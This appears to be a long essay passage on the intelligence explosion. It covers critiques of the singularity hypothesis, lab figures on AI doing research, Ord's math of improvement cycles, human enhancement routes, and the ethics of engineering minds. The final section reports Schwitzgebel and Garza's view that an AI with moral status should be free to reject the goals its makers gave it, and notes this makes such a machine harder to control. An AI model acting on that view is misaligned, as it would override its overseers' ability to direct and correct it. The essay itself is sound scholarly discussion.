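The best-known recent critique is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024). He argues that advocates have not justified their prediction that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it: good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, physical resources are limited, and intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

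Thorstad also criticises two well-known arguments for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in ability led to the computer in one case and to nothing important in the other. Thorstad convincingly replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

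The other argument is from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In one of its models, AI doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Bostrom assumed that a constant amount of effort had been doubling the power of AI systems every 18 months, but chip research has risen 18-fold since the 1970s. Thorstad is right that this undermines Bostrom's model, but the software loop doesn't need the same assumption. It allows for ideas getting harder to find, and depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

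Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first, and argues that using AI doesn't help because the remaining fish are just as hard to catch whoever is fishing. But AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement, but the growth of the workforce also compounds over those rounds. If r stays above 1, that growth outweighs the decline in every round. His objection therefore works only if r is below 1 or will soon fall below it, and estimates of r range from below 1 to above it.

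His point about bottlenecks has better support, especially from Ho and Whitfill's correction for computing and from the second of Whitfill and Wu's two models. Still, a bottleneck that limits research to 10 or 30 times its present speed is very different from one that stops the acceleration at the start. Physical limits must also stop the growth eventually, but they could be far above the human level.

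The argument that intelligence lags behind computing power is weaker. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. But chess ratings are a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. Thorstad also challenged advocates to name a plausible measure of ability that has grown exponentially. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, now has one, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI can complete with 50% success. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days counting only from 2023. The trend shows that large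 increases in useful ability are possible, but it doesn't prove that AI can keep improving itself, because the tasks mostly involve software and growing computing power explains over half of the trend.

Thorstad gives good reasons to reject the idea that self-improving AI must lead to an explosion with no clear limit. The critique is less effective against the possibility of a burst that makes AI research ten times faster for a year or two. Such a burst would require much weaker assumptions and could still take AI well past the human level.

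### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, with people supervising only at a high level, up from about 1 per cent in March. To get this figure, the company sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and had its own models rate how far AI had taken it over. Outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings.

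OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI. But its GPT-6 model fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, though how much depends on the task. Statements like these show how widely the companies use AI, but not how much it speeds up their research.

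Cunningham and colleagues use several kinds of data to make a rough estimate of how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. That estimate is very uncertain because people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, but Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

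*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this as the start of Good's intelligence explosion, while others see AI tools as an ordinary convenience, like spreadsheets in place of paper. At 9 per cent, both groups could accept the same facts about today. They disagree about whether AI, unlike spreadsheets, will contribute more and more to its own development as it becomes more capable.

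### What each figure measures

A company can have AI write nearly all its code without making much faster progress. If programming took up a quarter of its researchers' time, making it instantaneous would speed up their work by only a third. Progress could also look steady because AI's help was just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each of the usual measures covers only part of the process:

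| Measure | What it indicates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | How much programming AI has taken over | Who decides what to build, and whether research goes faster |
| Share of work led by AI | How much of the present job AI can do | How much more work gets done as a result |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | How quickly AI is becoming able to do harder work | How much of real research consists of longer tasks |
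| Computing needed for a given result | How much work AI can do on the same computers | The tasks that AI can't do at all |
| Pace of progress in new models | The combined effect of everything | Whether the cause was AI, more staff or more computers |

Tadepalli explains why the third and fourth measures both matter. In the usual equation, enough weak researchers equal one strong one. This implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

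An intelligence explosion through software alone would need both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its own tasks ever faster, but research would still be held up by the tasks left to people. Capability gains alone would spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, leaving less for each. Tadepalli calculates a separate return to research for capability and efficiency, with central estimates of 3.45 and 1.07 respectively. Both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion.

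The capability figure comes from the lengths of METR's tasks. Judging by how long people needed for 96 of these tasks, each time the length AI can manage doubles, it can take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The true figure would be lower if real research contains more long projects than METR's tests, and Tadepalli's range goes down to about 30 per cent.

Efficiency is more uncertain. Prices suggest that the computing needed to reach a given score on a hard science test falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Another estimate, limited to improvements that work equally well in training runs of any size, puts the gain at 9 per cent a year. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for efficiency and the other inputs. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves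 out the computing needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will choose research directions better than any person, which makes an explosion look less likely than it should.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the simulated explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. AI companies could probably measure this rate much better than outsiders. They could also publish how much of their computing goes to running automated researchers, which would show how large that workforce already is. Cunningham and colleagues looked for this figure and found no public data from any company.

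## How long one round of improvement takes on each route

An improvement loop can be strong but slow. If each generation of researchers were twice as able as the last, their ability after 25 years would depend mostly on whether a generation lasted six months or 25 years. Ord calls this length the generation time, a term from the study of population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The generation time also determines whether growth could reach infinity at a finite date, which is the mathematical meaning of a singularity.

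### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any exponent above 1 sends A to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses powers of A, and that growth can be faster than exponential without doing the same. The simplest example is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A itself grows exponentially, so it is finite at every date, and so is A. A squares itself about every 0.69 units of time, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, and therefore infinite time.

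Ord's general test adds up the time that each small gain takes. If dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this total is finite. With f(A) = A² and a start at 2, the total is half a unit of time. With f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, although A passes a thousand trillion in under four units of time. Someone watching such a process could easily mistake it for one with a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI ability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date.

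Growth at a rate proportional to A log A could describe a population of AI researchers in which each one's usefulness rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to believe. But the range of equations between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Raising log A to any power above 1 produces a singularity, and if ideas become harder to find, growth could easily drop below this range. If improvement happened continuously, Ord would treat this intermediate case as little more than a footnote.

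### Why the rounds have to get shorter

Improvement happens in steps, because someone has to build each better system before it can help build the next. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI improvement may take months or years.

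Suppose that A starts at 1 and each round adds A², so its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If A grew continuously at the rate A² per round, it would reach infinity by the end of the first round. When A grows in steps, it always stays finite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

Ord's "Singularity Theorem" says that a stepped process reaches infinity at a finite date only if it meets two conditions:

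- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes.
- A eventually passes every finite level.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity, however much A grows in each round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years. A singularity then follows even if the gains are small, provided that they don't shrink too fast. Adding only 1/n to A in the nth round is enough.

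The doubling time of A is a poor substitute for the generation time, because it can fall towards zero if each round achieves more, even when the rounds stay the same length.

### What sets the minimum for AI

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how rounds of improvement might shorten fast enough to produce a singularity. Suppose AI researchers do the work of improving computer chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until chip speed reaches infinity after four years. But if each new generation of chips took at least three months, the process would settle at four doublings a year, or sixteenfold annual growth, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

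Ord thinks some minimum like this is very likely. A loop that improves AI could take seconds if it rewrites the software that directs a model, months if it develops better training methods, or decades if it replaces the machines that print the most advanced chips. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of useful changes unless the longer ones advance too.

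An intelligence explosion might therefore have several phases. AI would first improve exponentially, at a pace set by human research. As AI took over the work, the rounds would shorten and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the rounds could shorten no further, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, if each round still improved AI by the same proportion. Finally, AI's abilities would level off as they approached a limit set by its design, training data or available energy.

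Even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year, so the absence of a true singularity is little reassurance. An infinite measurement would also mean less than it seems to. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, which could happen on a narrow set of tasks. Ord thinks METR's measure of task length has a similar weakness.

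Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the time spent training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because beyond that length a company would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, so a round of improvement includes more than that run.

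Companies could also choose shorter runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining it would take six doublings, because developers would use one to halve the length of training runs instead of making models smarter. Acceleration would therefore take only about 20 per cent longer. The delay is greater if full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In one simulation, software quality goes to infinity in 16 months with retraining, compared with 5 months without it. These calculations show that retraining need not prevent acceleration, but they don't refute Ord's argument that the acceleration must end, because neither includes a minimum length for training.

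*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates how much a fixed development time limits the speed of AI self-improvement. Its model has a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which compares how much a better AI system helps later research with how quickly that research gets harder. When this number is above 1, an extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the gain can at most double every six months, however many researchers and computers the company adds.

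### Three routes over 25 years

Ord writes only about AI. The comparison below applies the idea of generation time to the other routes. It uses rough guesses for the length of a round and assumes that every round doubles research ability.

| Route | Length of one round | Doublings in 25 years | Research ability after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fast rounds | 6 months | 50 | About 1,100 trillion times |
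| AI, slow rounds | 1 year | 25 | About 34 million times |
| Adult enhancement | 5 years | 5 | 32 times |
| Culture, new methods | 5 years | 5 | 32 times |
| Culture, new institutions | 25 years | 1 | Twice |
| Heritable enhancement | 25 years | 1 | Twice |

Having more enhanced children every year would produce a steady supply of researchers, but each generation would still need 25 years to grow up and train. In the United States, research effort has had to double every 13 years just to keep economic growth steady. If that rate holds, one doubling in 25 years would be too slow even to keep growth steady.

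Cultural progress has no single cycle time. A paper can reach researchers around the world within weeks, a new method may take years to become part of normal training, and institutions often change over decades. Hardly any paper doubles what researchers can do, so counting each one as a round would greatly overstate cultural progress. Quick changes usually bring small gains, while the large gains from better universities or funding systems tend to come slowly.

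The same doubt applies to AI, because nobody knows whether each round would double its research ability. Much smaller gains could still add up. At 5 per cent per six-month round, AI would improve more than elevenfold in 25 years, and heritable enhancement would have to match that in a single generation. Shrinking gains, which Chalmers's proportionality thesis rules out, are a more serious problem. If the first round doubled AI's ability and each later percentage gain was half the one before, fifty rounds would improve AI less than fivefold, with nearly all the gain in the first three years. Short rounds are therefore a decisive advantage only if improvements don't become harder to find too quickly.

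Repeated selection of embryos in the laboratory would shorten only one part of the genetic cycle. Five rounds of six months each would take two and a half years, but the resulting children would still need 25 years to become researchers, so nobody would benefit until year 27.5. If each round doubled research ability, those children would be 32 times as able as today's researchers, though selection would probably achieve far less. The scientists choosing the embryos would be no more able in the fifth round than in the first. Repeated selection therefore increases each generation's gain without shortening the generation much, and by Ord's theorem a loop that always includes a childhood can't produce a singularity.

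Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. A researcher could have a treatment and then help design the next one. Five years per round is optimistic, since researchers would first have to find a treatment that works and then wait to see its effects. If people also needed ten years to master a new field with their improved minds, a round would take 15 years, and 25 years would allow only one doubling. A brain emulation could avoid most of these delays because its owners could copy it and run it faster, so its cycle would be more like AI's.

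### How the routes affect one another

AI could speed up biology and neuroscience, but it would help adult enhancement much more than heritable enhancement. Suppose a genetic method needs five years of laboratory work and then 25 years for the children to grow up. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall from 30 years to 25.5. With the same speedup in development, an adult treatment that needed four years of development and one year of recovery and learning would take 1.4 years instead of five. Chan and colleagues mention, as a speculative possibility, that AI could help develop brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster.

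Enhanced adults could start improving AI within one round of adult enhancement, whereas enhanced children could help only after AI had completed 25 or 50 rounds of its own.

Such influences can form longer loops, in which AI improves genetics, genetics produces better researchers, and those researchers improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If a 10 per cent improvement at each stage led to an 8 per cent improvement at the next, a 10 per cent improvement in AI would lead, after three links, to a further improvement in AI of only about 5 per cent. One round of the loop would also take as long as all its stages combined, including the researchers' childhood.

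Burtsev shows that a group of AI laboratories could have self-amplifying progress even if none of them would alone. For example, if each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to only 0.7 of an improvement there in the next cycle, each laboratory's gains would fade in isolation. If the laboratories share results and each improvement also leads to 0.5 of an improvement at the other, the total is 1.2, so their gains grow. AI, enhancement and culture might reinforce one another in the same way, though nobody has measured the links between them. Publishing, hiring and copying are cultural processes, so culture may contribute most to AI by connecting the laboratories.

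Institutions can also change the generation time directly. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI abilities may increase within a given period, and requiring outside evaluation of new systems before companies use them internally. If an evaluation took three months and a system had to pass before anyone could use it to build its successor, each round would take at least three months. Rules on clinical trials likewise set a minimum time for each round of enhancement. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. AI might help governments decide faster, but Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish.

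### When the slowest route sets the pace

When routes are substitutes, meaning each could do the work without the others, the one that improves fastest soon does almost all of it. Suppose AI and enhanced adults each start out producing one unit of work on finding better training methods, and AI's productivity doubles every year while the adults' doubles every five. After ten years AI produces 1,024 units and the adults produce four, for a total of 1,028, which is hardly more than AI produces alone.

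The result is very different if every project needs both AI and enhanced adults. Suppose each does one step, the steps must be done in sequence, and each step takes a year at first. Ten years later, AI's step takes less than nine hours and the human step takes three months. Projects are then only about eight times as fast as at first, and making AI infinitely fast would speed them up almost no further.

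AI could substitute for cognitively enhanced people in much of AI research, because AI systems can already write programs and run experiments. But, as Tadepalli argues, more researchers can't always replace better ones. If AI remained poor at choosing research directions, people would still have to choose them, and enhancing those people could speed up the whole process. Enhancement would add much less once AI could choose as well as they did.

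Physical and institutional steps are harder to replace. Chan and colleagues think that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulatory approval still took a long time. For computing power, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning new capacity and using it. At recent growth rates OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. A singularity requires rounds of improvement to get shorter, but these get longer as computing capacity grows.

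Governments could also legally require human approval, however capable AI became. Institutions would then set the pace of AI as well as of enhancement. A 25-year ban on AI research would remove the fastest route and give heritable enhancement time to complete its first round.

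## Moral arguments for and against engineering minds

A fast route to a singularity could still be wrong to take. Most philosophers who have written about the ethics of engineering minds were considering human enhancement, and they usually assumed that it would one day be safe. Some of their arguments also apply to AI systems that might have minds.

### Should parents choose the best child?

In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), the philosopher Julian Savulescu describes a couple with two IVF embryos. Tests find nothing wrong with either, except that one has a predisposition to asthma. Savulescu argues that the couple should choose the other embryo, and more generally that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. He applies this principle to genes for intelligence as well as disease, and thinks it holds even if such choices increase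 inequality. He would let doctors persuade parents but not force them.

The child with asthma could hardly complain about either choice, because without this one the child would never have existed. Sparrow (2011) explains in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* that this makes the case awkward for theories based on rights, since neither choice makes any particular person better or worse off. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can instead compare the two possible lives.

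Sparrow thinks this reasoning leads to conclusions few people would accept. In any environment, one set of genes will nearly always offer the best prospects, so all parents there should want the same child. If another couple's spare embryo has better prospects than any of their own, they should use it. In a racist or sexist society, they should choose a child with the favoured skin colour or sex.

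In response to the last point, Savulescu argues that people should address injustice by changing society, not genes. Sparrow objects that parents would then give up some of their child's welfare for a social goal, as the old eugenics demanded. That alone does not make their choice eugenic, because parents who send a child to the local school for the sake of the community do the same and are not considered eugenicists.

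The principle of procreative beneficence is easier to defend in a weaker form. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) objects that Savulescu moves from claiming that parents have *some* reason to want the best for their children to claiming that they must try to produce the best child possible. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) speak of "a significant moral reason", which other reasons could outweigh. A couple might reasonably care more about avoiding IVF or having a child who is genetically theirs. Since embryo selection currently offers only a few IQ points, the reason to use it for intelligence is probably not very strong.

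The philosopher John Harris calls enhancement a duty. Rubin's (2008) critical review of Harris's book *Enhancing Evolution* reports the argument that enhancement has the same goal as education, so if one is good, the other is too. In *Getting better all the time*, Harris gives the example of research that might make human cells resistant to HIV and cancer. Such resistance would be an enhancement because it goes beyond normal human functioning, yet hardly anyone would object to it.

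The example works well against people who reject all enhancement. The comparison with education is weaker, because a good goal doesn't justify every way of reaching it. Wanting a child to play the piano, for instance, doesn't justify locking the child in a room with one. *Enhancing Evolution and Enhancing Evolution* accepts that enhancement is permissible but argues that Harris takes a strong case too far by making enhancement a duty.

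### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever people have now. To illustrate the bias, they cite a survey of Californian electricity customers. Of those with reliable service, 60 per cent preferred to keep it and only 6 per cent wanted a cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58 per cent preferred to keep it and 6 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

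The reversal test is a way of looking for this bias:

1. Take someone who believes that a safe increase in human intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether a decrease would be good. Nearly everyone says no.
3. The person must then believe that present intelligence is at a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
4. Intelligence could have many possible levels, and few of them can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one.
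5. If the person can't explain the coincidence, bias is a likely explanation.

The test doesn't always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings, which is a good reason to leave height alone. Bostrom and Ord consider whether similar arguments justify leaving intelligence as it is. Schools might have to rewrite their courses for cleverer children, for example, but they would only have to do so once, and the benefits would last. Enhancement might also bring unknown dangers, but it could help people deal with pandemics and other dangers they already face.

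The double reversal test tries to take all these considerations into account. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to make up for the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become cleverer than they were before the poison arrived. If they should not poison the water again to prevent this, Bostrom and Ord argue, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

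But people may reject the second poisoning because poisoning anyone seems wrong, whatever its effect on average intelligence. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two cases may differ morally for reasons other than their consequences, and they claim to compare only the consequences. It is hard to be sure that anyone responding to the story judges it by consequences alone.

Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can answer the reversal test in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel questions whether status quo bias is always irrational. Someone may reasonably keep an old friend when a slightly better one is available, and might also want to keep human nature as it is.

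For anyone hoping to hasten a singularity, a more important limitation is that the test is less decisive for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote. A wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum, so the test supports a gain of 5 IQ points better than the gain of 105 that Benson-Tilsen hopes for.

### Has evolution already tuned the brain?

One good answer to the reversal test would be that natural selection has already found the best level of intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, take this possibility seriously. Medicine often fails even to repair the body, so people should be wary of claims to improve a healthy one. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans haven't already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. As with Algernon's law, there are ways to meet it,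 and they accept three:

- Conditions have changed. Food is no longer scarce, which matters because the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns about 60 per cent. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, which matters less now that doctors can perform caesareans.
- People want something other than what evolution rewards.
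- Evolution couldn't reach the improvement. A useful trait might require several mutations that are harmful separately, whereas a genetic engineer could make them all at once.

A treatment that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories would pass easily. Modafinil is more doubtful because it lets people sleep less, and scientists don't fully understand what sleep does besides saving energy.

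This is a sensible way to choose which enhancements to investigate, but an enhancement that passes the test may still be unsafe. A plausible explanation based on food and birth canals would not have predicted the extra pain that the NR2B mice seemed to feel. The test also can't show that an enhancement is morally right. It does weaken the common moral objection that changing human nature is arrogant, if people mean that it will probably go wrong.

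### Sandel on children as gifts

The political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks enhancement would be objectionable even if it went perfectly. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) first rejects several common objections. Designing a child doesn't take away the child's freedom to choose its own genes, because nobody has that freedom. Genetic enhancement wouldn't make sport newly unfair either, since some athletes already have better genes than others. If only rich parents could afford taller children, governments could subsidise the treatment for everyone else.

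Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement, a "drive to mastery" that fails to appreciate talents and children as gifts. People choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they have to love whatever children they get. This teaches parents humility and what the theologian William May calls "openness to the unbidden". Sandel thinks healing a sick child is different because it allows the child's natural abilities to develop. He agrees with Harris that genetic enhancement resembles intensive tutoring, but concludes that something is wrong with intensive tutoring too.

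Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, replies that humility towards the unbidden makes sense if God has chosen it for us. Without God, what parents don't choose is left to chance, and parents who care about the result have reason to improve it. Natural reproduction already involves considerable control, since people choose their partners and use contraception. Banning a technology to preserve the unbidden would itself be an attempt at mastery. Kahane also points out that people will still face many things they can't control.

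Embryo selection supports that last point, because a chosen child's actual IQ can differ greatly from the prediction. Bostrom and Ord concede, though, that Sandel's argument may pass the reversal test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they do now, rather than exactly as much.

Sandel also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. He argues that successful people owe something to others partly because they did nothing to deserve their talents. If talents became achievements, the successful might feel they owed nothing, just as people who knew they would stay healthy might stop buying health insurance. This is a good argument about adults who enhance themselves, but it works less well for children, because someone whose parents paid for better genes has done no more to deserve them than someone who got them by luck.

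### Habermas on being the author of one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with the child than with the parents' attitude. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his 2003 book *The Future of Human Nature*, he describes a young person who learns that someone else designed some of her traits. Ambitious parents have always pushed their children towards music or mathematics by talking and giving reasons, so a child can argue, refuse, or later work out why they did it and break free. But she can't argue with an intention her parents have built into her genes. If she rejects it, she may no longer see herself as the "undivided author" of her own life.

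Habermas adds that this would create a new kind of inequality. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, but a designed person can never change places with the designer. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

Harris replies that few children would survive if parents needed their consent for everything irreversible, including vaccination. Parents who decide *not* to enhance a child also decide without the child's consent. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, thinks replies like this often miss the point, because Habermas has already explained why he treats disease differently. A better objection, Pugh suggests, is that if people can see themselves as free only when nobody chose their genes, then curing a genetic disease before birth should threaten their freedom too. A mother's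 diet also affects her child before birth, so other people's decisions affect everyone from the start of life.

*Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* argues that some critics misread Habermas when they accuse him of believing that genes fix a person's life. His argument depends on what the child *knows*, and it could hold even if the genes had little effect. It is therefore partly a psychological prediction, and Habermas himself wonders whether people might get used to the idea and not be troubled by it. Nobody can test this prediction yet, because the children chosen by polygenic score are still too young. His worry also seems more serious for a talent that suits one career than for general intelligence, which is useful in almost any life a child might choose.

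### Agar on changing too much

Nicholas Agar defended parents' freedom to enhance their children in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), but in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he opposed *radical* enhancement, which would raise abilities far above anything now possible for humans. He argued that much of what people value depends on having roughly human abilities. After a large enough enhancement, someone who loves playing chess with a friend might find both the game and the friend as dull as noughts and crosses.

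Agar thinks people could have good reason to refuse enhancement even if it would leave them delighted. He compares it to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which the people whom aliens have replaced are quite content, but humans still have good reason not to join them.

Bostrom and Ord point out that children also lose interest in much of what they once loved, and nobody thinks it bad for them to grow up. This is a fair reply, although the first radically enhanced person, unlike a growing child, would not be joining adults who already share the new interests. Agar's argument also applies mainly to people who already have attachments to lose. A child with enhanced abilities from birth would have no such attachments, but might find it hard to share a life with its parents. Agar does not object to modest enhancement, so his argument applies mostly to the large gains that an intelligence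 explosion in humans would require.

### Inequality, disability and the history of eugenics

If only some people can afford enhancement, they could use their advantages to buy more of it for their children. Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test to this objection too. Few people think the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage, so opponents need to explain why making the rich cleverer would be bad. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read until everyone could.

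The comparison with reading is less reassuring than it looks, because people can teach their neighbours to read but can't pass better genes on to them. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test also has a gap. Either a gain or a loss for a person of average welfare would increase inequality, so that person's current level is a local optimum for equality. They favour using public health care to make enhancement cheap.

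The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom they quote, doubts that even equal access would help, since an advantage disappears once everyone has it. That is true of getting into Oxford, but curing a disease helps everyone, however clever the other researchers are.

Adrienne Asch and other critics of prenatal testing argued that selecting against a disability sends a hurtful message because it treats one trait as all that matters about a person. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a difference that need not make someone worse off, and that much of the harm comes from how society treats disabled people. Savulescu and Kahane reply by redefining a disability as a trait that lowers someone's well-being in their particular circumstances, whether or not the trait is normal.

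This definition avoids saying that disabled people are worth less, but parents still have to judge which lives will go better, and they may judge badly. Pugh mentions deaf parents who don't regard deafness as an affliction. Selection for intelligence raises the same problem. Sandel quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, as saying, "If you really are stupid, I would call that a disease."

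Governments have acted on views like Watson's before. During the twentieth century, more than thirty American states legalised compulsory sterilisation, and officials sterilised over 60,000 people, many of them labelled "feeble-minded". The Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and then murdered large numbers of disabled people.

Supporters of enhancement say that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive, and that parents choosing freely is quite different. Sandel disagrees and compares two American sperm banks. One opened in 1980 to breed clever children from Nobel laureates, though few would donate. The other has no such mission but looks for tall, college-educated donors because its customers want them. Sandel thinks anyone troubled by the first should be equally troubled by the second.

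That understates how much coercion matters, since no customer of either bank lost the ability to have children. Sparrow's argument is more worrying. If enhancement is a moral duty and only consequences matter, it is hard to explain why the state should never enforce that duty. Savulescu and Harris both oppose enforcement, but a government might accept their case for the duty without accepting their opposition to enforcing it.

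### Duties to artificial minds

A company that builds an AI system decides far more about it than any parent could about a child. This matters morally only if the system can have experiences or has some other property that gives it interests of its own, and nobody knows how to test for that.

Because of the uncertainty, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that a system could suffer if it were conscious, had a sense of itself, had negative states, and couldn't help identifying with them. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake might produce enormous suffering.

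In practice, it would be hard to decide what such a ban should cover. Developers who have no idea whether their system is conscious can deny knowingly risking anything, and the ban might cover some of the research that could settle the question. A moratorium would also prevent artificial minds from having good lives. Metzinger gives much more weight to preventing suffering than to making those lives possible, but not everyone would.

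In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza begin from the simpler principle that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. An AI system could in principle have everything about a human that matters morally, and being made of silicon or having a designer doesn't seem relevant. They argue that people might owe such a system more than they owe a human stranger because, like parents, they would be responsible for its existence and much of its character.

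In their 2020 chapter *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a conscious space probe designed to want nothing more than to fly into the sun for science. They think its makers have wronged it even though it dies happily, and that an AI with human-level moral status should value its own life and be free to reconsider the goals it was given. Steve Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* (2012) argues, by contrast, that it can be permissible to create artificial people who sincerely enjoy serving us.

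This is a much stronger form of Habermas's objection, since the probe's makers chose its deepest desires, not just a talent. The objection also conflicts with Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile. A machine that is free to reject its makers' goals is harder to control, and one that cannot reject them may be a slave if it has a mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza would avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. That would prevent the conflict but might rule out much of the AI that companies want to build.

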